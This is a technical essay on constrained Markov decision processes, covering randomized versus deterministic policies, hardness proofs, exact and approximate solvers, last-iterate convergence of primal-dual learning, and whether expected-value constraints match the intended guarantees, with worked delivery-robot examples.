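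Medium speed is appealing partly because it respects both limits on every trip, while the random policy breaks one of them on every trip. If the limits had to hold each time, medium speed would be the best policy even for an agent that may randomize. McMahan and Zhu (2023) prove more generally, in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, that if a random policy meets a budget at every step of every possible run, some deterministic policy also meets it and earns at least as much. A random policy is a mixture of deterministic plans, each of which must stay within the budget, and the best of these plans earns at least the average. A deterministic policy can earn less than a random one when the limits apply to averages or probabilities over many runs.

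A deterministic policy also doesn't stop individual runs from exceeding a limit that holds only on average. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random or runs out of fuel. A deterministic policy would prevent the random lane changes, but if the limit applies only to expected fuel use, the car can still run out on a trip that uses more than expected.

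### A middle route

Suppose the delivery robot has a third route, with a payoff of 5 and an arrival probability of 0.91. It is the best deterministic choice because it meets the requirement of 0.90 and has a higher payoff than the slow route. But a robot that may randomize can reach the same arrival probability by mixing the fast and slow routes, with an expected payoff of 6.33. The third route is therefore below the straight line that joins the other two, and it doesn't improve the best random policy, which still has an expected payoff of 6.67.

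For the same reason, no weight on arrivals makes the middle route the best choice. With a weight of λ, the middle route scores 5 + 0.91λ. It beats the fast route only if λ is above 45.45 and the slow route only if λ is below 14.29, which cannot both be true.

| Price λ | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 18 | 14.1 | 13.8 |
| 20 | 26 | 23.2 | 23.6 |
| 33.33 | 36.67 | 35.33 | 36.67 |
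| 50 | 50 | 50.5 | 53 |

The Lagrangian bound is still 6.67, while the best deterministic payoff is 5, so the duality gap is 1.67. The robot loses exactly this much by not randomizing. In every finite constrained MDP, the duality gap for deterministic policies equals the loss from not randomizing. For any fixed Lagrange multiplier, the combined problem has a deterministic optimum, so the bound is the same whether or not the agent may randomize. With randomization there is no gap, so the bound equals the best payoff from a randomized policy.

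A reward of 1 for taking the middle route and 0 for anything else would select that route, and a similar reward could select any other deterministic policy, but the designer has to know which policy to select first. If the requirement rose to 0.93, the robot would keep taking the middle route and miss the requirement. The designer can find a reward for arriving without knowing the right route in advance, but that reward leads the robot to the wrong one.

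### The Hamiltonian-cycle proof

The robot can easily find the best of three routes by checking them all. But a problem with 20 states and two actions in each has more than a million deterministic policies, and no known method avoids searching an exponential number of them in the worst case. Even deciding whether any of them meets the constraints is NP-hard. Szepesvári's proof, which follows an idea of Feinberg's, starts from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, a classic NP-complete problem. The problem is to decide whether a set of places joined by one-way roads has a round trip that visits every place exactly once.

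The proof turns a map with N places into an MDP:

1. Each place is a state, and each road out of a place is an action that always leads to the road's other end.
2. One place is the depot, where every run starts. The agent earns 1 whenever it leaves the depot and nothing otherwise.
3. The discount factor is 1/2, and the constraints require the expected total to be exactly 1/(1 − γᴺ). Two inequalities express this, one with the reward and one with its negative.

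A deterministic policy always takes the same road out of a place, so the agent follows a fixed path. If it never returns to the depot, it earns 1. If it first returns after m steps, it repeats the same loop forever and earns

1 + γᵐ + γ²ᵐ + … = 1/(1 − γᵐ).

The agent therefore earns the required total only if m = N. The loop also cannot pass through any other place twice, because the agent would take the same road from that place each time and circle forever without reaching the depot. A loop of N steps without repeats visits all N places, so it is a Hamiltonian cycle. Conversely, an agent that follows a Hamiltonian cycle earns exactly the required total. A fast method for checking the constraints would also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem.

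The same question is easy to answer if the policy may randomize. Suppose a map has four places: a depot, A, B and C. From the depot, the agent can drive to A and back, or to B, after which it shuttles between B and C forever. Always driving to A earns 4/3 and driving to B earns 1, so neither earns the required total of 16/15. An agent that chooses A with probability 1/4 at each visit to the depot earns 1/(1 − 1/16) = 16/15, so it meets the constraints even though the map has no Hamiltonian cycle. In general, a linear program can find such probabilities or show that none exist.

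The proof needs two constraints. As an earlier section explained, a deterministic policy is enough when there is a single threshold and nothing else to maximize, so ruling out randomization does not make feasibility harder to check in that case.

### The knapsack problem

Finding the best deterministic policy is hard even with a single constraint, because the problem contains the knapsack problem. McMahan's 2025 paper, *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, encodes it as an MDP in which the agent sees one item at a time and takes it or leaves it. Suppose the expected total weight may not exceed 10:

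| Item | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 12 |
| B | 5 | 9 |
| C | 5 | 8 |

An agent that may randomize can start with the item that has the highest value per unit of weight. It takes A, which leaves room for four fifths of B, so it takes B with probability 4/5, for an expected value of 19.2. Without randomizing, the best choice is B and C, with a value of 17. The designer cannot find this choice by computing the random policy and rounding B's probability to 0 or 1. Rounding down would leave only A, with a value of 12, and rounding up would exceed the limit.

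This kind of hardness can arise even when policies are allowed to randomize. McMahan and Zhu show that the problem with a budget that every run must meet is NP-complete even with one state and two actions, although some deterministic policy there does as well as any randomized one.

### Exact search with yes-or-no variables

Dolgov and Durfee find the best deterministic policy with a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. They keep the frequencies x(s, a) and add a variable Δ(s, a) for each action in each state, with these conditions:

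Δ(s, a) is 0 or 1,

Σₐ Δ(s, a) ≤ 1 for every state s,

x(s, a) ≤ M Δ(s, a) for every pair.

An action can have a positive frequency only if its Δ is 1, and each state has at most one such action. M is a constant at least as large as any frequency the solution might contain. For a discounted occupancy measure that sums to 1, M = 1 is enough.

Solvers usually handle such programs by branch and bound. They first allow fractions and solve the resulting linear program. If the solution randomizes in some state, they split the problem into cases that each rule out some of the actions there, and repeat. Each case's linear program bounds the value of any policy in that case, so the solver can discard the case if the bound is worse than the value of a policy it has already found. This often avoids most of the search, but the number of cases can still grow exponentially.

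Dolgov and Durfee's method also covers rewards and costs with different discount factors, for which they knew of no earlier practical algorithm. Determinism can help here. Each discount factor needs its own set of frequencies, and all the sets must belong to the same policy. If the policy is random, the ratios between frequencies must match across the sets, which is not a linear condition. A deterministic policy avoids this condition because every set can share the same yes-or-no variables.

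Problems without discounting are harder because a frequency is then an expected number of visits, which may be very large. Schmalz and Trevizan prove that this number is at most 1/p raised to the number of states outside the goal, where p is the smallest positive transition probability. With p = 1/2 and 20 such states, the bound is about a million, and they show that some problems reach it. If M is too small, the program may exclude the best policy or report that no policy exists. If M is too large, rounding errors can let the solver return a randomized policy. For example, when M is a million, a solver that treats 0.000001 as zero would permit a frequency of 1 for a forbidden action.

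They offer two remedies. The first increases M until the program has a solution, uses the cost of that solution to calculate a safe value of M, and solves the program again. This procedure never stops if the problem has no feasible policy. The second replaces M with a constraint that at most one frequency in each state may be positive, an option that standard software provides.

### Search by price, then by rank

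Hong and Williams (2023), in *An anytime algorithm for constrained stochastic shortest path problems with deterministic policies*, use multipliers to narrow the search. Their algorithm first finds the multipliers that give the best Lagrangian bound, keeping the best feasible policy it finds along the way. It then lists deterministic policies in order of their combined score at those multipliers, starting with the best. CARL, a planner that Schmalz and Trevizan later built for randomized policies, uses the same framework to find its multipliers.

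For the delivery robot, λ is 33.33. After subtracting 0.90λ, the fast and slow routes both score 6.67 and the middle route scores 5.33. The fast route is infeasible. The slow route is feasible and has a reward of 4, but the middle route replaces it because it is also feasible and has a reward of 5. If there were more routes, the search could stop once the next score was 5 or lower, because a feasible policy's reward never exceeds its score. Searching in order of score thus finds a policy that no value of λ selects, but it may require examining many others first.

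The algorithm is "anytime", meaning an operator can stop it early and use the best policy found so far. This helps only if the algorithm has already found a feasible policy. On a stacking problem with three blocks and no feasible policy, Schmalz and Trevizan stopped it after 30 minutes, when it had gone through 3,000 policies without reaching an answer. Their own method reported within a second that no solution existed.

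That method applies the yes-or-no program to only part of the state space. It estimates the cost of continuing beyond that part, without ever overestimating it, and adds states as the current best policy reaches them. Once the policy stays within the explored part, it must be optimal. Schmalz and Trevizan compared the methods on 30 instances of each problem, with a limit of 30 minutes per instance. The table gives the number of instances each method solved and its mean time on those instances, with their own method represented by the version without M.

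| Problem | Full program | Hong and Williams | Schmalz and Trevizan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone rescue, 5 × 5 grid, one fuel limit | 0 | 30 (229 s) | 0 |
| Two elevators, one waiting and two hidden passengers | 30 (276 s) | 29 (125 s) | 0 |
| Printer with one unreliable part, limit on failures | 0 | 30 (54 s) | 30 (17 s) |
| The same printer, with a limit on cost as well | 0 | 0 | 30 (17 s) |
| Driving with flat tyres, two limits | 30 (372 s) | 30 (349 s) | 30 (30 s) |
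| Driving with flat tyres, four limits | 30 (583 s) | 0 | 30 (45 s) |

Searching over multipliers works well when some multiplier leads directly to a good feasible policy. With a single constraint, a high enough multiplier always leads to a feasible policy. With several constraints, lowering one cost may raise another, and there may be no multipliers at which the best policy is feasible. In the driving problems, suitable multipliers exist, but many infeasible policies tie with the feasible ones, so the search still has to check the tied policies one by one.

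### Approximation in polynomial time

An operator who can accept a slightly lower payoff has another option. McMahan's 2024 method finds the lowest cost at which the agent can earn a given payoff. For the delivery robot, the cost is the probability of losing the parcel, which may be at most 0.10. The lowest cost is 0.02 for a payoff of at least 4, 0.09 for at least 5 and 0.20 for at least 10. The highest payoff within the limit is 5, so the method selects the middle route.

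When there are many steps, the agent carries a demand v, the expected payoff it still has to earn. In state s it chooses an action a and a new demand v(s′) for each possible next state, such that

r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ≥ v.

The method takes the lowest-cost choice that satisfies this condition. This resembles the risk allowances that McMahan later used for chance constraints, with payoff in place of risk. Dividing the demand among next states is again a knapsack problem, and the method rounds demands down to make it manageable. Lower demands are easier to meet, so rounding never raises the cost above the budget, but it can reduce the payoff by up to a chosen ε.

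McMahan thereby settled a question open for nearly 25 years, since Feinberg's hardness proof. *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* (2022) had used a similar calculation of the lowest cost for each rounded payoff, but only for models with local transitions. The 2024 method allows one constraint, on the expected cost or on the cost of every run, but not a chance constraint. Rewards must not be extremely large compared with the size of the problem. If the operator wants a percentage guarantee, they must instead be nonnegative. The guaranteed running time grows with the fifth power of the number of states and the seventh power of the number of steps, so doubling the number of steps can multiply the time by 128.

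The 2025 method described earlier for chance constraints instead keeps the full payoff and allows a small excess over the limit. It can also find deterministic policies under several limits on expected cost, provided that costs are not extremely large and the limits are few. The bound on its running time contains the seventh power of the number of steps with one constraint and the nineteenth power with three.

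Both methods produce policies with memory, since the agent has to remember its current demand or allowance. The agent may therefore take different actions on two visits to the same state, which Dolgov and Durfee's policies never do. If an operator insists on one action per state, allowing a small tolerance does not remove the difficulty. In the Hamiltonian-cycle problem with 20 places and γ = 0.95, a full cycle earns 1.559 and a loop of 19 steps earns 1.606, so a policy within 0.02 of the required total must still follow a full cycle.

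### Losses in published problems

Published experiments on deterministic policies mostly measure how long the policies take to find, and seldom compare their payoff with that of the best random policy. The clearest figures come from small examples, such as one that Schmalz and Trevizan describe in a talk on their paper. A ship must reach a goal in as few moves as possible. At the start it has two options, each reaching the goal with probability 1/2. If the safe option fails, the ship is back where it started. If the risky one fails, the ship is in rough water and needs one more move, which causes 4 units of damage. Expected damage may not exceed 1.

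Always choosing the safe option takes 2 moves on average and causes no damage. Always choosing the risky one takes 1.5 moves but causes an expected damage of 2, which is more than the constraint allows. The best random policy chooses the safe option with probability 2/3 at each attempt and takes 1.75 moves on average. (The slides give a probability of 1/2, which is correct if the policy instead chooses an option at random once, before the run.) A policy with one fixed action per state must always choose the safe option, so it takes 14 percent more moves than the best random policy.

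A deterministic policy that can remember the ship's first attempt loses nothing. It can choose the safe option first and the risky one if that fails, for an average of 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75 moves and an expected damage of 0.5 × 2 = 1. The uncertain result of the first attempt provides the randomness that a coin flip would otherwise supply. The loss in this example arises only when the policy can use neither memory nor chance.

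| Problem | Size | Best with chance | Best with one action per state | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip from A to B | One decision, three actions | Cost 2.6 | Cost 7 | 169% |
| Delivery with a middle route | One decision, three actions | Payoff 6.67 | Payoff 5 | 25% |
| Ship | Two states and a goal | 1.75 moves | 2 moves | 14% |

Requiring a deterministic policy causes no loss in some larger problems. Schmalz and Trevizan report no duality gap for their stacking problems with seven and eight blocks, which limit the number of blocks destroyed by explosives. Since the gap equals the loss from requiring determinism, the best deterministic policy there does as well as the best random one. The five-block arrangement did have a gap, but they do not give its size. In more than 90 percent of their instances with two elevators, the best policy without the constraints already satisfied them, so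 adding the constraints caused no loss either. These benchmarks are artificial, so the results are weak evidence of how often a real constraint forces a choice between randomizing and accepting a loss.

With one constraint, an operator can estimate the loss in advance. At least one of the best random policies mixes two deterministic policies that differ in a single state, and at least one of those two is feasible. Always using the feasible one changes the payoff only in runs that reach that state. If 1 percent of runs reach it and the choice there can change the total payoff by at most 6, determinism lowers the average payoff by at most 0.06 per run. The delivery robot loses much more because it faces its choice on every run.

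## Whether learning algorithms find the right random policy

A planner that knows the transition probabilities can compute the right odds for a random policy, as CARL does, but a learning algorithm has to find them by trial and error. The most common learning method for constrained problems often fails to settle on them. Its policy swings between extremes, such as always fast and always slow, and only the average over all of training has the right odds. Several modified algorithms do settle, and recent papers prove how quickly, though mostly for problems small enough to store the policy as a table.

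### Primal-dual learning

The common method is called primal-dual because it adjusts the policy (the primal variable) and the multiplier (the dual variable) together:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its payoff V(r₀) and its constrained total V(r₁).
2. Change the policy slightly, in the direction that raises the combined reward r₀ + λr₁.
3. Raise λ if the policy missed the threshold, and lower it if the policy exceeded the threshold.
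4. Repeat.

The dual method described earlier finds the best policy for each value of the Lagrange multiplier before changing the multiplier. Primal-dual learning makes one small update to the policy and one to the multiplier in each round, so each round takes much less computation.

For the delivery robot, with q the probability of the slow route and η the step size, the two updates are

new q = q + η(0.18λ − 6),

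new λ = λ − η(0.18q − 0.10),

where both use the old values and q must stay between 0 and 1. At the solution, q = 5/9 and λ = 33.33, both brackets are zero and nothing moves. Now suppose that λ is right but q is 0.1 too high. More parcels arrive than necessary, so λ falls. The fast route then scores higher, so q falls too. By the time q is back at 5/9, λ is well below 33.33, and q keeps falling. Then too few parcels arrive, λ rises, and the same thing happens in the other direction.

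With infinitely small steps, the pair (q, λ) would circle the solution forever at the same distance. With real steps, each update multiplies the distance by √(1 + (0.18η)²), so the pair spirals outward. If 0.18η is 0.1, the distance grows from 0.1 to 0.164 in 100 steps. After about 300 steps, the swings are wide enough for q to reach 1, where the robot always goes slow. Moskovitz and colleagues show the same spiral in the simplest game of this kind, where one player picks x to make xy small and the other picks y to make it large. Each step in that game is at right angles to the line to the solution, so it increases the distance.

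The swings also appeared in a simulated walking robot with a limit on its height. Learning looked stable when averaged over several training runs, but in a single run the robot alternated between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground. The quality of the final policy depended on when training stopped.

### Which variable should move faster

In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári simulates a problem with one state and two actions. The first action has a cost of 1 and the second a cost of 0, and the agent must take the first with a probability x of at least 1/2. The solution is x = 1/2 with a multiplier of 1. At update k, either x or the multiplier moves with step size 1/k, and the other moves with the larger step size 1/√k. When the multiplier takes the larger steps, x settles at 1/2, slowly and with oscillations. If x takes them instead, the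 multiplier settles but x keeps swinging between 0 and 1.

This happens because the fast variable adjusts fully before the slow one changes much. A fast x reaches its best response to the current multiplier, so x goes to 0 if the multiplier is below 1 and to 1 if it is above 1. A fast multiplier grows large while x is below 1/2 and shrinks towards zero while x is above 1/2, which pushes a slow x back towards 1/2.

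Most published algorithms instead update the multiplier slowly and the policy quickly. According to Szepesvári, Borkar (2005) and Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2019) both did this. Borkar suggested that the policy would still converge to the best one, which the simulation contradicts. The usual arrangement is simpler to analyze. It also lets the designer use any existing MDP algorithm for the fast policy updates, whereas slow updates need an algorithm that changes the policy gradually.

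The evidence for the reversed arrangement is also thin. It rests on a noiseless simulation and on Danskin's theorem, a result about optimizing one variable while another responds optimally. The theorem requires the best multiplier for each policy to be finite, but here it is infinite whenever the policy breaks the constraint. Szepesvári had seen no complete proof that the method works, and found the oscillations worrying even in such a simple example.

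### Averaging over training

The oldest remedy is to let the policy keep swinging during training and average over the policies this produces, as in the game that Zahavy and colleagues propose. The agent picks one of these policies uniformly at random, and the expected totals of this mixture policy approach the best achievable values as training continues.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* that such an average hides how badly the individual policies behave. If the delivery robot's training alternates between the two routes in the right proportion, the average arrival rate is 90 percent, but 4/9 of the stored policies deliver only 80 percent of their parcels. The agent also has to store every policy, which takes a lot of memory if each one is a large neural network.

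In a small problem, the designer can avoid the storage by converting the mixture into one per-state randomized policy, as described earlier. Averaging a network's parameters does not generally give the same policy. Suppose a single parameter sets the log-odds of the slow route, ln(q/(1 − q)), and training swings between +10 (almost always slow) and −10 (almost always fast). With 5/9 of the rounds at +10, the average parameter is 1.11, which gives a slow share of 0.75 instead of 0.56. With swings between +100 and −100, the averaged parameter would make the robot go slow almost every time. In a two-state test, Moskovitz and colleagues found that averaging the policies worked when the policy was stored as a table, but averaging parameters did not converge.

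Practitioners usually skip averaging and deploy the last iterate, the single policy the algorithm produces just before it stops. The guarantee for the mixture does not cover that policy.

### Optimistic updates

An optimistic update replaces the current gradient, the direction of steepest improvement, with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. This extrapolates the recent change, so each variable begins to turn before it has overshot. For the delivery robot, q moves by

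η × [2(0.18λ − 6) − (0.18λ′ − 6)],

where λ′ is the price one round earlier, and λ changes in the corresponding way. With 0.18η = 0.1 and the same starting error of 0.1, the distance from the solution falls to 0.061 after 100 steps instead of growing to 0.164.

Moskovitz and colleagues built their method, ReLOAD, on this idea and proved that its last iterate converges when it works directly with occupancy measures. Both variables need the optimistic update, because they can keep circling if only one has it. Changing only the multiplier's update is therefore not enough to fix an existing algorithm.

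In ReLOAD, the policy reaches the right mixture by changing together with λ. This is consistent with the tie at the right multiplier, even though the reward becomes almost fixed as λ converges. In the ReLOAD experiments, an agent trained from the start with the multiplier fixed at its estimated final value did worse.

With neural networks, the agent keeps a copy of its previous value estimates so that it can compute both gradients from the same data. On five simulated control tasks known to cause oscillations, ReLOAD scored higher on average than the alternatives. The walking robot, for instance, learned to move forward on its knees, which kept it under the height limit. This is a good solution, but it compromises between two behaviours rather than choosing randomly between them. The experiment shows that optimism reduces oscillations, but it does not show that optimism finds the right probabilities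 when no compromise exists. Moskovitz and colleagues concede that they have no theory for neural-network policies. They also note that an established benchmark used extreme thresholds specifically to avoid oscillations, so good results on it are weak evidence that an algorithm can handle this problem.

### Entropy regularization

Another remedy changes the objective so that the right random policy is its only optimum. At each step, the designer adds a bonus to the reward equal to the entropy of the action choice times a constant τ, called the temperature. Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. It equals −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each available action, and is zero for a deterministic choice and highest when all actions are equally likely. The earlier impossibility proof does not cover such a bonus.

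For the delivery robot, the regularized objective at a fixed price λ has exactly one maximum:

q = 1 / (1 + exp((6 − 0.18λ)/τ)).

At τ = 1, a price of 34.57 gives q = 5/9. The share now changes gradually with the price, whereas without the entropy term it jumps from 0 to 1 at 33.33. How gradually depends on the temperature:

| Temperature τ | Price that gives 5/9 | Slow share if the price is 1% too low | Slow share if the price is 1% too high |
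|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.57 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 33.46 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | 33.35 | 0.003 | 0.998 |

At a temperature of 0.01, a robot with a price error of 1 percent behaves almost like one with no entropy term. A high temperature avoids this but can distort the policy. With only two routes there is no distortion, because the arrival requirement alone determines q. But if the robot also has the middle route from the previous section, with a payoff of 5 and an arrival rate of 0.91, the entropy bonus makes it use that route too. At τ = 1 and the right price, it takes the middle route on 12 percent of trips, and its payoff drops from 6.67 to 6.51. At τ = 0.1, it takes that route less than once in a million trips.

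The temperature also limits how fast the price λ can move. In an earlier example, λ moved by 10 times the shortfall or surplus in each round and ended up cycling between 32.6 and 34.2. If the robot instead uses the regularized policy at τ = 1, each round removes about 8 percent of the remaining price error once λ is close to 34.57, so the price and the odds both settle. At τ = 0.01, each round turns a small error into one seven times as large in the opposite direction, and the swings return. Preventing this would require reducing the step size from 10 to below 2.5. An accurate answer therefore takes long training, because it needs a low temperature, which requires small steps.

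### A quadratic penalty

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, use an older technique from optimization, in a paper from May 2026. The augmented Lagrangian penalizes the square of the shortfall. With one constraint and a penalty weight β, the policy maximizes

V(r₀) − (β/2) × (shortfall of V(r₁) below θ₁ + λ/β)²,

and a policy with no shortfall pays nothing. The square bends the straight line that caused the tie. For the delivery robot, the maximum is at

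q = 5/9 + (λ − 33.33)/(0.18β),

provided this lies between 0 and 1. At the right price, the unique best policy is therefore exactly the right mixture, whatever β is. With β = 1,000, a price error of 1 percent shifts q by only 0.002.

λ also does not need to start at the right value. If it starts at zero, the best q is 0.370 and the arrival rate is 0.867. The method then adds β/2 times the shortfall of 0.033, which raises λ to 16.67. In this example, each round halves the error in λ, so q rises to 0.463, 0.509 and then 0.532.

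The penalty in this objective depends on the policy's overall arrival rate, so in effect the weight on each arriving parcel changes whenever the policy does. Standard MDP methods that assume a fixed reward therefore don't apply. Lu and colleagues instead solve each round with a gradient method and prove that this works if every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. The guarantee weakens quickly when some of those probabilities are small, which they name as its main limitation for problems that fit in a table.

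### How fast the last iterate converges

These papers measure speed by how many gradients an algorithm computes before its last iterate is ε-optimal, meaning that the payoff is within about ε of the best and no constraint falls short by more than about ε. Ding and colleagues use an entropy term for the policy and a quadratic term for the multiplier, and update both with the same step size. The combined problem has a single solution, and their policy converges towards it. Their proof assumes that some policy strictly exceeds the threshold, and the algorithm must keep every action's probability above a small minimum.

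The fastest results without an assumption about starting states come from the same group as the augmented Lagrangian paper. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, October 2026) starts with a nested method. An inner loop nearly solves the entropy-regularized problem for each value of the Lagrange multiplier, and an outer loop then adjusts the multiplier. Entropy helps by making the dual function smooth. Without it, the function's slope for the delivery robot jumps from −0.10 to +0.08 at a multiplier of 33.33 and is never zero, so a method that follows the slope has no point at which to stop.

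They then show that the inner loop can be cut to a single policy update. A small change in the constraint's Lagrange multiplier changes the best policy only slightly, so an update that starts from the current policy can stay close to the best one. If the algorithm also solves the problem accurately for the initial multiplier before changing it, the remaining error stays small throughout training. With K policy updates per multiplier change, the number of gradients grows roughly as 1/ε raised to the power 2 + 3/2ᴷ. The exponent is 3.5 for one update, 2.75 for two and 2.375 for three.

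| Method | Gradients needed, roughly | Factor for ten times the accuracy | Every state a possible start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, entropy | 1/ε⁶ | 1,000,000 | Required |
| Lu and colleagues, May, quadratic penalty | 1/ε⁶ | 1,000,000 | Required |
| Lu and colleagues, October, one update per price | 1/ε⁵ | 100,000 | Not required |
| The same, with an accurate start | 1/ε³·⁵ | 3,200 | Not required |
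| The same, nested | 1/ε² | 100 | Not required |

The table leaves out logarithmic factors and constants, and the constants can be very large. In the October paper, the bound on the Lagrange multiplier's step size contains a factor of (1 − γ)³, which is one millionth at γ = 0.99. The main theorems also assume that the algorithm knows the exact value of each policy, which a learner has to estimate. Ding and colleagues also give an optimistic method whose error shrinks by a constant factor per step, but Lu and colleagues point out that its rate depends on constants that may be unbounded.

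None of these guarantees ensures that the final policy is feasible. The October method, for example, pulls the multiplier λ slightly towards zero in every round to speed up convergence. If the pull is μλ, the process settles where the shortfall equals μλ. For the delivery robot at τ = 1 with μ = 0.0001, the arrival rate settles at 89.7 percent. The designer can compensate by setting a higher target, as Ding and colleagues suggest. A target of 91 percent would reduce the robot's payoff by a third of a unit.

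The experiments agree with the theory on small problems. On a two-action problem, a standard primal-dual method oscillated while the October method settled at the optimum. On a small tabular problem, the October method converged faster than five others, including ReLOAD and the May method, and did not oscillate. The October method's inventors ran these tests and tuned every method by searching over settings. In a similar test in the May paper, Lu and colleagues picked the settings that came closest to the known optimum while missing the threshold by at most 0.001, which a user who does not know the optimum could not do.

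The advantage of methods with proven guarantees is less clear when the policy is too large to store in a table. The May paper tested this case with a policy that was a simple function of 60 features of the state and action. The quadratic-penalty method still converged, but ReLOAD and a version of Ding and colleagues' method did poorly. PPO-Lag, a widely used Lagrangian method without such a guarantee, did about as well as the quadratic-penalty method. Lu and colleagues likewise describe their method as comparable to PPO-Lag on larger simulated robot tasks.

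### Language models

A developer may want a language model to give the most helpful answers possible while keeping the rate of harmful ones below a limit. Reinforcement learning for such models usually includes a penalty for departing from a reference model, typically the model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty is τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. At a fixed multiplier, the best probability of each answer y is then proportional to

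reference probability of y × exp((r₀(y) + λr₁(y))/τ).

If the reference model assigns all answers equal probability, this penalty is entropy regularization. In general, the penalty also makes a random policy the unique optimum, but it favours answers that the reference model already tends to give.

Suppose a model can answer a prompt fully or cautiously. The full answer has a helpfulness score of 10 and is harmless with probability 0.80, while the cautious one scores 4 and is harmless with probability 0.98. These numbers match those of the two routes, so with a 10 percent limit on harmful answers, the best policy is again to answer cautiously 5/9 of the time. If the reference model is cautious only 20 percent of the time and τ = 1, the multiplier must be 42.27 rather than 34.57. If the reference model never gives the cautious answer, no multiplier can make the trained model give it.

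Last-iterate convergence matters because a developer normally releases one trained model, not a random draw from all the versions that training produced. The theorems above do not settle whether that model will meet its limit. The October paper extends its results to policies that depend on a fixed set of features, provided the features can represent the required values with an error of order ε⁴. A language model changes its features during training, so the developer has to measure the harmful rate of the final model directly.

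That measurement holds only for the way the model generates text during the test. Language models ordinarily draw each word at random, so they can carry out a random policy without an added mechanism. But operators often make the draws less random after training. If the first word decides between the two answers and the operator halves the sampling temperature, the odds of the cautious answer rise from 5:4 to 25:16, a probability of 0.61. If the model always picks the most likely word, it gives the cautious answer every time, and its helpfulness score drops from 6.67 to 4.

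## Whether a guarantee over many runs is the guarantee wanted

Even with exactly the right odds, the delivery robot meets its 90 percent requirement only until it draws a route. Once it draws the fast one, that parcel's chance of arriving is only 80 percent. The operator has kept the promise over all deliveries, but a customer whose parcel went by the fast route may have thought the promise applied to that parcel.

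### Drawing again

Suppose the operator applies the requirement again after the draw, while the robot is still at the depot. The fast route fails the requirement, so the robot redraws until it gets the slow route, which takes 1.8 draws on average. The robot then always goes slow and earns 4, so the benefit of mixing is gone. Even if the robot may replace a "fast" result only once, it goes fast on only 20 percent of trips, delivers 94.4 percent of parcels and earns 5.19 instead of 6.67.

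The random policy therefore works only if the robot acts on the result of the draw. That result comes while the robot can still take the slow route, so an operator who lets it leave on the other route is knowingly choosing one that fails the requirement for this parcel. Defenders of the policy can point out that every probability changes as facts come in. A parcel on the slow route also ends up either delivered or lost, and no route would satisfy a requirement that had to hold once the outcome was known. Most such facts, however, come too late for the robot to change routes.

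### Haviv's example

The same conflict can arise when all the randomness comes from the environment. Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, used such a case to argue that constraints on expected frequencies are the wrong kind. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, work through the numbers in Haviv's example.

A run starts in state x and moves with equal probability to state y or to a group of states that it can never leave. In that group the agent earns nothing and spends 20 percent of its time in bad states, whatever it does. At y the agent chooses between action a, which leads to a reward of 10 per step, and action b, which leads to 20 per step with 10 percent of the time in bad states. The expected share of time in bad states, measured from x, may not exceed 12.5 percent.

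Always choosing b at y would give a share of 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15, which is above the limit, so an agent with one fixed action at y has to choose a. If the run had started at y, the agent could have chosen b, because 10 percent is within the limit. The group with the 20 percent rate still rules out b, even though an agent at y can no longer enter that group. The best plan from x is therefore not the best plan from y, which violates Bellman's principle of optimality.

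One reply is that the operator set the requirement for x, not for y. Runs that miss y account for 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 of the permitted 0.125. That leaves 0.025 for the half of runs that reach y, so the limit at y is 0.025 / 0.5 = 0.05, and b exceeds it. Chong and colleagues prove that, under standard optimality conditions, a policy that is best from the start is also best from every state it can reach, provided the limit at each state is recalculated in this way. Bellman's principle then holds in a modified form.

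They doubt that this would satisfy Haviv, and their own example shows why. Someone has a small chance of winning a lottery and wants to limit the expected frequency of being broke to 30 percent. Without a win, this person is broke 20 percent of the time, or 40 percent after buying a yacht. A winner can save the money or squander it. If the chance of winning is 1 percent, the limit has no effect on what a winner may do. Even if squandering always left a winner broke, the expected frequency would be only 0.99 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.208. The best plan that doesn't randomize is to forgo the yacht but squander any winnings. In Haviv's example, the limit was too strict at y because it still counted bad runs that could no longer happen. Here it is too loose for a winner because it still counts the good runs without a win, which can no longer happen either.

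Haviv proposes a sample-path constraint, which must hold in every run with probability 1. This constraint stops the lottery winner from squandering the money. In Haviv's example, though, it leaves no feasible policy, since half of all runs spend 20 percent of their time in bad states whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues therefore suggest limiting only what the agent can control, with a separate limit on each group of states it can choose to enter. The agent then picks b whether the run started at x or at y. But the overall share of time in bad states, starting from x, is now 15 percent, so this doesn't help an operator who must keep the total below 12.5 percent.

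### Carrying the allowance forward

*A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) calls the behaviour that results from judging risk only at the start "irrational". In one of its examples, the first step costs 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the agent must keep the variance of the total cost below 25. If it spends 10 at the second step in both cases, the total is 10 or 20 and the variance is exactly 25, which is too high. It can meet the limit by spending 20 if the first step cost 0 and 10 if the first step cost 10. The total is then always 20, but the agent wastes 10 whenever the first step costs 0.

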